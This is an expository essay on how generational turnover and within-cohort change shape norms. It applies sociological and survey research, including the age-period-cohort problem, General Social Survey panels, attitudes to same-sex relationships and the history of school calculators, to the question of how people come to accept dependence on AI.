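# Generational turnover and the acceptance of dependence on AI

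## What cohort replacement is and how it is told apart from persuasion

Cohort replacement, or generational turnover, is change in a population that happens because older people die and younger people reach adulthood, without anyone changing their mind. A cohort here is everyone born in the same span of years. Sociologists contrast cohort replacement with within-cohort change, in which the same people come to think or act differently because somebody persuaded them, the new way is convenient, an employer insists on it, or they have grown older. Either process can change a society's norms, and a poll that reports a single national percentage looks the same in both cases.

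AI systems now draft letters, read medical scans and recommend decisions, work that people used to learn to do themselves. Suppose that in 2060 most people think it normal to be unable to write, diagnose or decide without AI. The people who objected in the 2020s may have changed their minds, or they may have died still objecting and been replaced by people who never understood the objection. Both processes can lead to the same level of acceptance, but they run at different speeds, and one is much harder to reverse than the other.

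"Dependence on AI" also conflates using AI, depending on it and accepting such dependence, which can change separately. An accountant who has a chatbot draft her letters is using AI. She depends on it if, when the service goes down, she can no longer write the letters or writes them far worse. Her brother has never used a chatbot but sees nothing wrong with adults who cannot write a letter unaided, so he accepts dependence without using AI or depending on it. A student might use AI daily, write perfectly well without it and feel contempt for classmates who can't.

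Dependence itself can arise in two ways. One is deskilling, which happens within a cohort, as when an accountant loses a skill she once had. The other is non-acquisition, which enters the population with each new cohort, as when a trainee twenty years younger never learns that skill because a machine did the task during training.

### Mannheim and Ryder

In *The Problem of Generations* (1928), the sociologist Karl Mannheim asked readers to imagine a society in which one generation lived for ever and none followed it. Its members would never have to pass anything on. They would carry their earliest experiences permanently and would have to teach themselves to forget. In real societies, forgetting happens through death, and birth brings what Mannheim called "fresh contact", in which new people meet the accumulated culture for the first time and take from it what suits their situation.

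Mannheim argued that what people absorb in youth without noticing settles into their "natural view of the world", and that they interpret later experience through that view, even when the experience contradicts it. He put the start of real questioning at about 17, and he cited the linguist Antoine Meillet's finding that a person's spoken dialect stops changing at about 25. Later writers call roughly this period the formative years. Older people may go on fighting an opponent all their lives, Mannheim wrote, while "for the younger people this adversary may be simply non-existent". This bears directly on norms about machines, because people who learned to write alongside chatbots may not see any question about using an AI draft, whereas those who learned earlier have something to compare it with.

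He rejected the assumption that the young were bound to favour the new, pointing to German student associations that were less progressive than the old liberals of his day. He also thought a shared birth year was not enough to make people alike. Young Prussians and young Chinese of 1800 had no formative experience in common, and even young Germans who lived through the same upheavals split into a romantic, conservative camp and a liberal one. A cohort's average opinion about AI could hide a similar split.

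The demographer Norman Ryder gave the idea its modern form in *The Cohort as a Concept in the Study of Social Change* (1965, reprinted 1985). He preferred "cohort" to "generation", which he thought had too many meanings, and he called the constant replacement of people "demographic metabolism". Lutz (2012) recounts in *Demographic Metabolism* that Ryder thought a society of immortals "would resemble a stagnant pond". Ryder also warned that turnover makes change possible but not necessarily beneficial.

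In his encyclopedia entry *Cohort Analysis* (1968), Ryder applied the point to technology, which he thought advances less by retraining older workers than by recruiting new ones. He also wrote there that socialization continues through life and that nobody should dogmatically rule out an adult's capacity to adopt new norms, a reservation that people who cite him sometimes omit.

### Age, period and cohort

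A poll might find that people in their twenties are much more relaxed about dependence on AI than people in their seventies. The gap could be an age effect, meaning that people of any generation become less relaxed about new tools as they get older, or a cohort effect, meaning that people keep an attitude they formed because of when they grew up. If a second poll ten years later found everyone more relaxed, a period effect would be another possible explanation, meaning that something about those years, such as better AI, changed attitudes at all ages.

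Epidemiologists learned from tuberculosis how easily the effects of age and birth cohort are confused. Over successive years, the age at which most tuberculosis deaths occurred seemed to be rising, which was hard to explain until Wade Frost rearranged the figures by year of birth in 1939. According to Ryder, the pattern of risk by age was much the same in every cohort, but each cohort's risk was lower than the previous cohort's. The older people in any given year were dying at higher rates partly because they came from worse-affected cohorts.

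Rearranging the figures does not always settle the matter, for a reason that Fosse and Winship (2019), in *Analyzing Age-Period-Cohort Data*, put at the centre of their review. A person's age is the current year minus the birth year. Anyone who knows two of the three numbers knows the third, so there is no way to hold two of them still and vary the other. Write the slopes for age, period and cohort as a, p and c, and leave out the constant:

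acceptance = a × age + p × year + c × birth year

Put "year − birth year" in place of age and the equation becomes:

acceptance = (a + p) × year + (c − a) × birth year

A survey that runs for decades can measure the two brackets, but not a, p and c separately. Suppose acceptance rises by 1 point a year within every cohort, and in any single year people born one year later are half a point more accepting. At least three explanations fit these invented figures exactly.

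| Story | Effect of ageing one year | Effect of one calendar year | Effect of being born one year later | Yearly rise in the whole population | Yearly rise if the period effect stops |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Times change, and youth leaves a mark | 0 | +1 | +0.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Times change, and people stiffen with age | −0.5 | +1.5 | 0 | 1.5 | 0 |
| People mellow with age, and youth leaves a deep mark | +1 | 0 | +1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

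(The last two columns assume that the mix of ages stays the same.) In general, an analyst can add any number to both the age and cohort slopes, subtract the same number from the period slope, and get an equally good fit. *Systematic simulation of age-period-cohort analysis* (2023) derives this by showing that the added terms cancel for every person at every date. More data of the same kind do not help. A single survey gives only the age slope minus the cohort slope, and following one cohort through life gives only the age slope plus the period slope, so neither design can separate the two slopes it combines.

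Fosse and Winship point out that forecasters who extend straight lines can ignore this problem, because every version of the fit gives the same forecast. The choice of version matters when a trend might break. In the table, if whatever drives the period effect stops, acceptance levels off in one version and keeps climbing as before in another.

The problem of separating age, period and cohort effects applies only to the straight-line part of each effect, so analysts can still detect bends and jumps. If acceptance jumped at every age in the same year and then resumed its old slope, ageing could not explain the jump.

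Estimating the slopes themselves requires an assumption from outside the data. Fosse and Winship warn that elaborate statistical methods often rely on unstated assumptions, and they favour stating weak assumptions openly and seeing how far those narrow the range of possible slopes. In the invented example, if ageing never makes people more accepting and being born later never makes them less so, the age slope must lie between −0.5 and 0, the cohort slope between 0 and 0.5, and the period slope between 1 and 1.5. These ranges exclude the third story but still allow a cohort effect of zero. Ryder, in a 1979 remark quoted in Fosse and Winship's *The Anatomy of Cohort Analysis* (2023), called the three-way separation "a question without an answer" and advised researchers to stop wasting time on it.

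### Splitting a change in two

Ryder's preference was to compare what happens inside cohorts with what differs between them. This asks less of the data, and it comes close to the question about 2060. A population's average is each cohort's share of the population multiplied by that cohort's own average, all added up. Between two surveys both the shares and the averages can move, and the total change splits exactly:

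change in the average = sum of (average cohort share × change within the cohort) + sum of (change in cohort share × average cohort level)

"Average" inside the brackets means the mean of the values from the first and second surveys. The first sum is within-cohort change and the second is turnover. A cohort that came of age between the surveys has no earlier level, so the analyst uses its level in the second survey and counts its whole share as a gain. For a cohort that died out, the analyst uses its level in the first survey and counts its whole share as a loss.

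Keskintürk (2026), in *Visualizing the Dynamics of Opinion Change*, does the algebra with starting values instead of averages, which leaves a third, interaction term. This term is large only when the cohorts gaining share are also the ones changing their views. Averaging over the two dates splits it equally between the other two terms. The interaction term is negligible in Keskintürk's example, American support for laws against interracial marriage.

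In a hypothetical town of 100 adults, two die and two come of age each year. Among those who die, 20% accept leaving all one's writing to an AI, compared with 70% of those who come of age. On average the town loses 0.4 accepting adults a year and gains 1.4, so acceptance rises by one percentage point a year even if no one changes their mind. If five of the 98 adults who remain also switch from objecting to accepting in a given year, acceptance rises six points that year, five from within-cohort change and one from turnover.

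Now suppose the town starts in 2026 with 20% acceptance at every age, the oldest die first, and no adult ever changes their mind. Acceptance reaches 54% in 2060 and levels off at 70% in 2076, when the last of the original adults has died and the people dying are as accepting as those replacing them. The effect of turnover therefore depends on the gap in acceptance between those who leave and those who enter, and without a gap even rapid turnover has no effect.

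The split is an arithmetic breakdown and doesn't identify causes. Suppose acceptance in every cohort in the town starts at 70% when its members come of age and falls one point a year, to 20% when they die fifty years later. Turnover still adds a point to the town's average each year, but ageing takes a point away, so the average never changes. A positive turnover term therefore doesn't prove that being born later had a lasting effect on anyone's views.

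The within-cohort term also needs careful interpretation because it combines period effects with ageing. Keskintürk lists further conditions, including that death, migration and willingness to answer surveys are unrelated to opinion within a cohort. If people who object to AI lived longer than those in their cohort who accept it, the cohort would become more opposed even if nobody changed their mind.

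The sociologist Glenn Firebaugh developed a regression version in 1989. *Attitudinal Change, Cohort Replacement, and the Liberalization of Attitudes about Same-sex Relationships* (Kranjac and Wagmiller, 2021) applies it to 45 years of American surveys. The analyst predicts each answer from the survey year and the respondent's birth year. The coefficient on survey year, multiplied by the years elapsed, estimates within-cohort change. The coefficient on birth year, multiplied by the change in the adult population's average birth year, estimates turnover. These coefficients are the two brackets from the age-period-cohort equation, so with the invented figures ten years would bring 10 points of within-cohort change and 5 of turnover, provided the average birth year also rose by ten. In an ageing population it rises by less. The method assumes that both trends are roughly linear, which suits a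 slow drift in opinion better than the arrival of a new technology.

This arithmetic guards against a mistake that Firebaugh (1992) describes in *Where does social change come from*. Commentators assume that public opinion changes because people change their minds, when it may also change because "publics change". He applied his method to American views of gender roles between 1972 and 1988 and found that turnover contributed steadily, while the contribution from individual change was erratic.

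### Two models of the individual

The decomposition deals in group averages. Underneath it lies a question about single people: when an adult gives a different answer this year from last year, does the difference last? Kiley and Vaisey (2020), in *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data*, reduce the rival views to an equation each. In the active updating model, a person's answer at time t is the previous answer plus a shock:

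y(t) = y(t−1) + shock

In the settled dispositions model it is a fixed personal baseline plus a shock:

y(t) = fixed baseline + shock

A shock here is anything that moves an answer at the time, such as a news story, a talk with a friend or a bad mood. Suppose a woman rates the acceptability of being unable to write without AI at 3 out of 10. One year a chatbot helps her through a difficult legal letter, which adds 2 to her rating, and no other shocks occur. Under active updating, her yearly answers run 3, 5, 5, 5, because each new answer becomes the starting point for the next. Under settled dispositions, they run 3, 5, 3, 3. Researchers need at least three interviews to tell the models apart, since both predict the move from 3 to 5.

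Kiley and Vaisey point out that, in their equations, active updating does not require good reasons or even conscious thought, and settled dispositions do not require firm opinions. Someone who answers almost at random around a fixed point still fits the settled dispositions model. The model also allows the whole population to shift abruptly in one direction for a while, as long as people drift back.

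The updating and settled dispositions models can both be true of the same person at different ages. Cohort replacement, as Mannheim and Ryder described it, requires people to update their views when young and settle into them later, because otherwise a cohort could not acquire a character of its own. Among American adults, Kiley and Vaisey found that the settled dispositions model fit better overall, with exceptions.

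The models differ on how fast a norm can change. If adults update actively, a norm can shift within a few years and at every age, because 80-year-olds are as open to a shock as anyone. If adults' views are settled, events shift opinion only temporarily, and lasting change happens only as adults die and young people turn 18. In the toy town, that means at most a point a year. By Mannheim's account, Auguste Comte reasoned in the nineteenth century that longer lives would slow progress and shorter ones would speed it up.

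The two models also differ on how attitudes reverse. Under active updating, a change lasts until new experiences or information counter it, so a scandal over failed AI diagnoses could undo in a year the acceptance that a decade of convenience had built up. Under settled dispositions, the same scandal would lower acceptance at all ages for a time, but most adults would then return to their earlier views, and only people young enough to still be forming theirs would remain less accepting.

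If the town's schools turned against AI writing in 2046, and only 20% of new adults accepted it from then on, acceptance among all adults would stay at its 2046 level of 40% for three decades. During that time, the people dying would still be the original adults, 20% of whom also accept it. Acceptance would start to fall in 2076 and return to 20% in 2096, fifty years after the schools changed course.

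Because of this inertia, Lutz argues, demographers can project the spread of a characteristic that stays with people from early adulthood, such as their highest level of schooling, for several decades with little uncertainty. *A Model-Based Method for Detecting Persistent Cultural Change Using Panel Data*, Vaisey and Kiley's 2021 follow-up, concludes that the same inertia can hold a cultural norm in place even while the information around people is changing.

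Both equations describe answers and habits, but unaided skills work differently. An adult who decides in 2050 that people ought to be able to write without AI has changed an opinion, and under active updating the change may last. If that adult never learned to write without AI, however, someone who can do it still has to teach them. Mannheim considered "some loss of accumulated cultural possessions" a normal result of new generations, and he thought it often worth accepting because it also clears away what is no longer useful.

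## Moral and political opinions since the 1970s

The General Social Survey has asked American adults many of the same questions since 1972, which makes it one of the longest records of how a country's norms change. In its first year, more than 40% of adults supported a law against interracial marriage. Three decades later, so few did that the survey dropped the question. Vaisey (2023), in *Cohorts and Cultural Change*, attributes about 85% of the decline to cohort replacement.

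In 2016 Vaisey and the sociologist Omar Lizardo compared cohort and period effects across a wide range of the survey's opinion questions. *Opinions on Hard-to-Discuss Topics Change More via Cohort Replacement* (Restrepo Ochoa and Vaisey, 2024) describes the 2016 study as a test of whether a person's birth date or the current year better predicts what that person thinks. Most beliefs stayed fairly stable within cohorts, which favours the birth date.

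Hout (2022), in *America's Liberal Social Climate and Trends*, examined 283 attitudes, behaviours and identities measured by the General Social Survey between 1972 and 2018. Differences between cohorts were larger than changes within them on 195 items (69%), although most items changed significantly in both ways. Hout uses the terms of the survey's founder, James Davis, who called differences between cohorts a society's climate and trends within cohorts its weather. Davis thought that during the Reagan years, people within cohorts were becoming more conservative, while differences between cohorts were making society more liberal.

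### How often an adult's change of mind lasts

The main survey interviews different people each time, so it can follow a cohort's average but not an individual. Between 2006 and 2014 it also ran three panels, each of which interviewed the same adults three times, about two years apart. Kiley and Vaisey used these panels to test the settled dispositions and active updating models on 183 items, from abortion and trust to churchgoing. They predicted each person's third answer from the first two:

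third answer = constant + β × [φ × second answer + (1 − φ) × first answer]

If people have settled dispositions, their first and second answers predict the third equally well, and φ is 0.5. If they actively update their opinions, the second answer predicts the third better, and φ moves towards 1. The other quantity, β, measures consistency and would be 0 if everyone answered at random each time.

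Interviewers asked 2,259 people on three occasions whether a woman who became pregnant through rape should be able to get a legal abortion. Between the first and second interviews, 257 of them changed their answers. If those people's underlying opinions were all fixed and only their answers varied, about half of them, 129, should have repeated the new answer in the third interview, but 147 did. Kiley and Vaisey treat the 18 extra people, less than 1% of the sample, as the evidence of lasting change. That count may be low, because the total would also be 147 if 37 people, still under 2% of the sample, had truly switched sides and the other 220 had split evenly.

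Kiley and Vaisey found no sign of updating on 75 of the 183 items, and on most of the others φ was only a little above 0.5. They estimated that, for most items, fewer than 1% of adults made a lasting change, and that the share was no higher than 5% for any item.

The method could miss some real change. Errors in recording answers or understanding questions look the same as temporary changes of mind, so they pull φ towards 0.5. The constant in the equation also absorbs any shift that moves everyone the same distance in the same direction, so such a shift would not change φ.

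Their follow-up, *A Model-Based Method for Detecting Persistent Cultural Change Using Panel Data*, partly addresses the second problem. It fits competing models to all three answers and tests each item in each panel separately, for a total of 536 tests. The settled dispositions model fitted better in 71% of them and the active updating model in 16%, while the rest were inconclusive. Vaisey and Kiley then tried a simpler model in which nobody updates and the national average stays constant. It fitted 83% of the cases acceptably, so uniform shifts cannot have been common, at least within four years.

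### Which changes last

Young people were somewhat more likely to change their views lastingly, but age mattered less than the idea of formative years might suggest. Kiley and Vaisey found some updating on 108 items, of which only 22 showed a consistent difference by age. Younger people updated more on most of those 22. On whether most people can be trusted and whether doctors should let terminally ill patients die, people over 30 showed no sign of updating. Older adults updated more on eight items, including whether ageing parents should live with their children, which many people have no reason to think about until middle age. The panels include only people aged 18 and over, so they cannot detect views that settle in adolescence. Kiley and Vaisey suspect that many views on gender and the family settle that early.

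Changes in public behaviour were more likely to last than changes in private opinion. Someone who starts going to church or to a bar makes friends there, which gives them a reason to keep going. People who switched political parties were more likely to stay switched than people who switched between calling themselves liberal and conservative. *A Model-Based Method for Detecting Persistent Cultural Change Using Panel Data* found evidence of settled dispositions in all three panels for 69 items, and of updating in all three panels for only three items: reading a newspaper, keeping a gun at home and going to a bar. The gun result supports the method, since a person who buys a gun usually still has it two years later.

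People also changed their answers durably when the thing they were asked about changed. Confidence in the leadership of the executive branch of the federal government showed the most updating of any item. Its φ was 0.95 in the 2008–2012 panel, which spanned a change of president, and 0.57 in the 2010–2014 panel, which fell entirely within Barack Obama's presidency. The wording stayed the same, but during the first panel the question came to refer to a different administration, so people could give a lastingly different answer without changing what they expected of a president.

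High-profile issues were another exception. All six questions on gay rights showed updating, in years when Obama and other leading politicians publicly changed their position on same-sex marriage. Opinion on legalizing marijuana also shifted considerably in recent years, but the panels showed only weak updating on that question, and Kiley and Vaisey attribute the shift primarily to cohort replacement. A rapid rise in the polls is therefore poor evidence that many adults have changed their minds.

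### Same-sex relationships

Kranjac and Wagmiller followed the share of Americans who say that sex between two adults of the same sex is "not wrong at all", which rose from 11.8% in 1973 to 58.3% in 2018. They used Firebaugh's regression method to split the rise into two components, first for the whole span and then for three shorter periods. The components, given in percentage points, do not add up exactly to the total because the trends were not quite straight.

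| Period | Total change | Within-cohort change | Cohort replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1973–1991 | +3.5 | −4.6 | +4.8 |
| 1991–2002 | +16.9 | +9.6 | +4.9 |
| 2002–2018 | +26.6 | +21.0 | +8.2 |
| 1973–2018 | +47.0 | +27.2 | +17.4 |

Acceptance barely changed until 1991 because more accepting cohorts were entering adulthood while existing cohorts were becoming less accepting. Turnover added between a quarter and half a percentage point a year throughout the period. Change within cohorts subtracted a quarter of a point a year until 1991, then added 1.3 points a year. Turnover alone would have brought acceptance to about 29% by 2018, half the actual level.

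In *Changing Attitudes Toward Same-Sex Marriage*, Lee and Mutz (2018) followed a national panel from 2008 to 2016. They also judge the shift too fast for generational replacement to be the sole explanation. Kranjac and Wagmiller list several developments that may have changed adults' minds: public debate began to treat the subject as a matter of civil rights instead of religious morality, more gay people came out to friends and relatives, and states began to legalize same-sex marriage. Their decomposition shows when adults changed their views, but it cannot separate the effects of these developments because they overlapped in time.

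When Kranjac and Wagmiller adjusted for changes in the population's education, religious attendance, political views, race, family structure and region, the estimated contribution of generational turnover over the whole span fell by 46%. Later cohorts were more accepting partly because they differed in these other ways, so growing up in a more tolerant time may account for only part of turnover's contribution.

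### Subjects that people avoid

Gay rights became a subject of constant public argument. Restrepo Ochoa and Vaisey studied whether norms change differently when people find a subject hard to talk about. They took 56 questions that the World Values Survey had asked in eight countries between 1981 and 2020: Argentina, Australia, Canada, Japan, Mexico, South Africa, Sweden and the United States. They asked 802 people from those countries to rate how hard most of their compatriots would find it to discuss each question, on a scale from 1 to 10. In most countries, abortion, euthanasia and suicide were rated among the hardest to discuss.

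For each question in each country, Restrepo Ochoa and Vaisey calculated a ratio that they call tau:

tau = variation explained by birth cohort alone ÷ variation explained by birth cohort and survey year together

Tau is near 1 when letting cohorts change over time adds almost nothing to the prediction, and near 0 when the prediction depends almost entirely on when the survey took place.

Opinions on hard-to-discuss topics had not clearly changed more or less than opinions on easy ones, but the changes that did occur followed cohort lines more closely. A topic one standard deviation harder to discuss had a tau about 0.15 higher, a modest effect that was similar across the eight countries. Changes within cohorts mattered more for confidence in institutions and for views on bringing up children. In Argentina, for example, confidence in the courts changed within cohorts around the time of the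 trials of the military dictatorship.

Restrepo Ochoa and Vaisey offer two explanations, which their data cannot separate. Sensitive beliefs may be so central to people's worldviews that people are not open to revising them. Alternatively, people who avoid a subject may never learn that others have changed their minds, so nothing prompts them to reconsider. The second situation resembles pluralistic ignorance, in which people misjudge one another's private views because nobody voices them.

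The raters were volunteers from online platforms, and the eight countries do not include China, India or any country with a Muslim majority. The ratings are also newer than the opinions they are meant to explain, so some subjects may have become easy to discuss because opinion had already shifted.

Tau for attitudes to homosexuality was about 0.67 in the United States, which seems to give cohorts a larger role than Kranjac and Wagmiller do. But Kranjac and Wagmiller divide up the rise in a national average, whereas tau measures how well birth year predicts individual answers, so it also reflects differences between old and young that existed all along. People born later also appear mostly in later surveys, so a model based only on birth year captures some of the change over time. Tau is therefore more useful for comparing topics than for estimating how much of a particular shift came from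 turnover.

### Older people and the one-funeral rule

Danigelis, Hardy and Cutler (2007), in *Population Aging, Intracohort Aging, and Sociopolitical Attitudes*, found that the attitudes of cohorts aged 60 and over often changed more than those of cohorts aged 18 to 39, most often towards greater tolerance. This runs against the expectation that older people change least because adults' views are mostly settled. The study used 25 rounds of the General Social Survey from 1972 to 2004, with 46,510 respondents according to the University of Vermont's *Aging Liberally*, and covered attitudes to historically subordinate groups, civil liberties and privacy. Conner (2008), in *Old Dogs, New Opinions*, reports that people over 60 became more tolerant of free speech for unpopular groups, while those under 40 became less so.

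This is evidence against the idea that people become rigid with age, but it conflicts less with the panel results than it first appears to. Danigelis and colleagues compared cohort averages over 32 years, while the panels followed each person for four. If 1% of adults permanently changed their minds in the same direction every two years, a cohort would move 15 points in thirty years but only two points in four, which a panel would barely detect. Differences in who dies can also shift a cohort's average, especially in old age. Older cohorts may also have had more room to move because they often started out less tolerant.

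Restrepo Ochoa and Vaisey cite a 2023 finding by the sociologist Philipp Lersch that adults do change, but only by small amounts compared with the lasting differences between people. A society can therefore have both older people who keep learning and a wide gap between its cohorts.

According to a saying loosely attributed to the physicist Max Planck, science advances one funeral at a time. Applied to intellectual life in general, this would mean that people seldom change how they work once their careers are under way. Underwood, Kiley and colleagues (2022), in *Cohort Succession Explains Most Change in Literary Culture*, tested that idea on 10,830 works of fiction from 1880 to 1999. The author's year of birth better explained 54.7% of the variation that time could explain, and the year of publication better explained the rest. Writers did change during their careers, so on this evidence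 the saying is only slightly more than half right about fiction. A profession can also replace its members without anyone dying, through retirement and recruitment, which work faster than mortality in the population as a whole.

Vaisey raises the possibility that the delay is useful, although the saying treats it as a drawback. Older cohorts may steady a culture, he suggests, much as statisticians keep a model from changing too much in response to its latest data.

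### Where delegating thought to AI fits

Several conditions favour within-cohort change in attitudes to AI. Using AI resembles the behaviours that adults adopt permanently. An office worker whose employer installs an AI system and whose colleagues share tips about it has the kind of outside support that helps a new churchgoer keep attending. Politicians and employers argue about AI in public, as they did about same-sex marriage. AI also keeps changing, so a survey question about trusting it with a decision refers to different systems in 2022 and 2026, much as the question about the executive branch came to refer to a different president.

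Computer use is a reason for caution, though. It had the fourth-largest change among the 283 items in Hout's study, and it differed sharply between cohorts. On a scale where 1 means perfect prediction, adding birth cohort to survey year raised the score by 0.35, while adding survey year to birth cohort raised it by only 0.13. For newspaper reading, the two increases were nearly equal, at 0.22 and 0.20. Part of the gap in computer use may reflect age, since retired people don't use computers at work, and Hout does not separate age from cohort. Still, a tool can spread among people of all ages and leave a wide gap between cohorts for generational turnover to close.

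Accepting dependence on AI, unlike using it, is a matter of opinion about competence and upbringing. One of the closest questions in the survey is whether children should learn to obey or to think for themselves. Kiley and Vaisey found that a small proportion of adults made lasting changes to their answers, even though the question was not in the news. Adults may therefore be open to changing their minds about dependence, though the finding doesn't suggest this would be quick.

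Shame, however, would slow the acceptance of dependence on AI. A manager may tell colleagues that she uses AI for spreadsheets but hide that she can no longer write a difficult letter without it. If many people hid their dependence, each of them would underestimate how common it was, and those who disapproved would have little reason to reconsider. AI use could then spread among people of all ages within a few years, while disapproval of dependence lasted for decades and faded mainly as the people who held it died.

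## Pocket calculators in schools

When pocket calculators became cheap, schools had to decide for the first time on a large scale whether to let children hand a mental task to a machine. Foxman and Duffin (1997) date the first production model to April 1970 in Tokyo in *Who Is Being Sensible About Calculators?*. By the end of the 1970s, calculators were common in homes and workplaces in many countries.

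Early opinion was mostly hostile. The Mathematics Teacher's *Computational Skill Is Passe* (1974) reports a poll of American teachers, mathematicians and laypeople in which 72% opposed giving every seventh-grader a calculator for personal use, although 96% expected calculators to let classes work on more realistic problems. Some respondents feared that students would use calculators as a crutch or become mentally lazy. One wrote that people always need to check "mechanical contrivances". Others objected to the cost and the risk of theft, or pointed out that nobody carries a calculator all the time. Falling prices, and later mobile phones, removed those practical objections without anyone having to change their views on mental arithmetic.

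Teachers and pupils used calculators without waiting for approval. In British Columbia, 62% of the teachers who answered the *Survey of the Use of Hand Held Calculators in Mathematics Classes* (1977) had already used calculators in class, although teachers interested in the subject were probably more likely to reply. *Using Calculators in Pre-College Education* (1981) cites a national assessment in which 75% of American nine-year-olds and 85% of 17-year-olds owned a calculator or could use one. By then, a school that kept calculators out of lessons could not stop pupils from using them for homework.

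### Endorsements and examinations

Professional bodies accepted calculators early. The National Council of Teachers of Mathematics, the main American association in the field, had recommended them by 1980. According to *Calculator Use and Incorporation in the Mathematics Classroom*, its 1991 position supported them in every grade and in tests. Australia's mathematics teachers' association took the same position in 1987. But when the US National Research Council called for more calculator use in 1989, *Academy Urges Nation To 'Wake Up' And Revamp Mathematics Education* (Rothman, 1989) still described the proposal as controversial.

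In England, most examination boards allowed calculators in at least some mathematics papers for 16-year-olds by 1978. In 1982, a government committee under W. H. Cockcroft asked the boards to let all candidates use them by 1985. It also found that many teachers, even in secondary schools, were resisting calculators, so the exam rules changed before much of the profession had accepted them.

Lessons changed much less than the endorsements suggest. An international study of 19 countries at the start of the 1980s found that calculators had a negligible influence on mathematics teaching. In 1990, according to NCES's *Calculators and Computers*, teachers reported that 47% of American fourth-graders had never been asked to use a calculator in mathematics class. Foxman and Duffin quote a British teacher-writer whose verdict in 1992 was "A Failed Revolution", meaning that it had never taken place.

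### Changed minds, new teachers or new rules

The largest recorded shift in opinion comes from Australia. *Calculator Use in Western Australian Primary Schools* (Sparrow and Swan, 1997) cites two surveys on whether children should use calculators between kindergarten and third grade. The share of teachers who said yes rose from 7% in 1980 to 75% in 1990.

Turnover alone could hardly have produced that change. If no serving teacher changed their mind, schools would have had to replace at least 68% of their teachers in ten years, even if every departing teacher was opposed and every newcomer in favour. If the two surveys are comparable, many serving teachers must therefore have changed their minds. The surveys may not be comparable, since the second was part of a project on teaching with calculators and could have reached sympathetic schools.

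Teachers also reported changing their minds about calculators. In a 1990 survey in Missouri, 45% of primary teachers said their opinion had changed, and experienced teachers had changed more than newly trained ones. Sparrow and Swan asked 1,297 primary teachers in Western Australia a similar question in 1995. About 23% said their opinion had changed considerably or a great deal in five years, while 54% reported little or no change. Those who had changed mentioned watching children work with calculators, advice from colleagues, training courses and using calculators themselves. Not all had become keener. One teacher had started out thinking calculators essential and now wanted children to do even complex operations in their heads.

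New teachers had different training, and several told Sparrow and Swan that university courses had shown them how calculators could help children learn. But Sparrow and Swan also observe that new teachers tend to adopt the habits of the staff they join, which would weaken the effect of turnover. The contribution of new teachers remains unknown. Neither Sparrow and Swan nor the Missouri researchers split their results by birth cohort in repeated surveys, so nobody can run the decomposition that sociologists have applied to opinion on same-sex relationships.

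Examination rules seem to have had the most influence on calculator use in classrooms. In Missouri, almost all secondary teachers allowed calculators in tests, but very few primary teachers did. Sparrow and Swan connect the greater change in secondary schools with the admission of scientific and graphing calculators to examinations. Some primary teachers in their study kept calculators out of class tests because outside tests banned them. *Incorporating Calculators into Primary School Mathematics*, by Carter, Ferrucci and Yeap, reports that Singapore's government required scientific calculators in the upper primary years. Examiners may also consult teachers when setting their rules. For *A Survey of the Use of Hand Calculators and Microcomputers*, Kupin and Whittington (1988) polled college mathematics teachers on behalf of the College Board, which runs the SAT college entrance test, while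 it was considering whether to admit calculators.

Teachers often supported calculators more in principle than in practice. In the 1990 Australian survey, 58% of teachers of the youngest children rarely or never used calculators, despite the 75% support. In Western Australia, 72% of teachers said all primary pupils should use them, but one who ticked that box added "Only in senior classes and only occasionally." The most common use was checking sums that children had already done by hand. Cambridge Mathematics (2017) cites a study in which 96% of teachers supported calculators in primary mathematics but 36% used them.

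Parents' views are harder to track over time. NEPC, an education policy centre at the University of Colorado, describes American parents in the late 1980s who felt adrift because their children's homework no longer resembled their own. Teachers in Western Australia reported similar complaints from parents, such as "That's not how I learnt - and I'm OK." Many of the people making this argument had left school before calculators arrived, so one might expect it to fade as parents who had used calculators at school replaced them. Surveys of successive cohorts of parents could test this, but the evidence from Western Australia is second-hand and covers one year.

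### What happened to arithmetic

Researchers tested early on whether calculators weakened pupils' arithmetic. In 1986 Ray Hembree and Donald Dessart combined 79 studies, most of which compared pupils taught with and without calculators. They concluded that using calculators in lessons did not generally harm arithmetic, even when pupils took the test with pencil and paper. The exception was fourth-graders of average ability, whose basic skills seemed to be held back by sustained use. Pupils scored much higher when they could also use calculators in the test. Adding nine more studies in 1992 did not change the overall findings.

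Aimee Ellington's 2003 meta-analysis of 54 studies came to a similar result. Pupils taught with calculators did better in both calculation and problem solving when the test allowed the device. When it did not, the results were mixed, but calculators did not hinder the development of skills. Only the tests without calculators can detect dependence, because the others measure what a pupil can do with help.

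Most of these experiments were short, and in many of them teachers kept teaching written methods alongside calculators. They show that children who are still being taught to calculate can use a calculator without much harm, but they cannot show what happens if schools come to value fluent arithmetic less and spend less time on it over several decades.

Comparisons across cohorts come closer to answering that question, and they show decline. LeFevre, Douglas and Wylie (2017), in *Declines in Numeracy Skill among University Students*, report that the speed and accuracy with which students solve problems such as 34 + 17 fell by 25–40% over about 20 years. In Northern Ireland, the average score on a broader test of mathematical reasoning fell from 53% in 1992 to 41% in a comparable sample in 2002. This looks like a failure to acquire the skill, since the later students had never become fluent.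 They still understood the idea of division, however. For problems such as 48 ÷ 6, they recalled the answer only about 40% of the time and otherwise subtracted repeatedly, worked from a fact they knew, or guessed.

The decline in Canada was correlated with the age at which students said they had started using a calculator. LeFevre and colleagues also blame the curriculum. In the late 1990s many Canadian provinces broadened school mathematics, which left less time for practising arithmetic, and later guidance encouraged children to use several strategies instead of the quickest one. They suggest that technology may have led schools to care less about basic skills, so the two explanations overlap. If so, calculators could have weakened the arithmetic even of children who hardly used them. The studies are also of university students, so changes in who goes to university could account for part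 of the decline.

An older decline in arithmetic skill is harder to attribute to calculators. *Computational and reasoning abilities in arithmetic* (Geary, Hamson and colleagues, 1997) cites the psychologist K. Warner Schaie's finding that, after adjusting for age-related slowing, Americans who started school in the 1920s and 1930s were better at arithmetic than those who started just after 1945. Those who started in the mid-1960s or later did worse still. The people who started just after 1945 had left school well before pocket calculators went on sale, so something else must have caused the first drop.

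Geary and colleagues gave arithmetic tests to 372 people in China and the United States. On sums such as 19 + 8 + 27, Americans aged 60 to 80 averaged 39 correct answers and Chinese people of the same age averaged 27, after an adjustment for differences in IQ and schooling. Among pupils in the last year of high school, the Americans averaged 36 and the Chinese 47, even though the American pupils came from advanced mathematics courses. Because everyone took the tests at about the same time, the data alone cannot separate the effects of age from those of birth cohort. Geary and colleagues argue that if arithmetic simply improved with age, older people should have had the same advantage over the young in both countries, but they did not. They attribute the pattern to schools, which they say got worse at teaching arithmetic in the United States and better in China.

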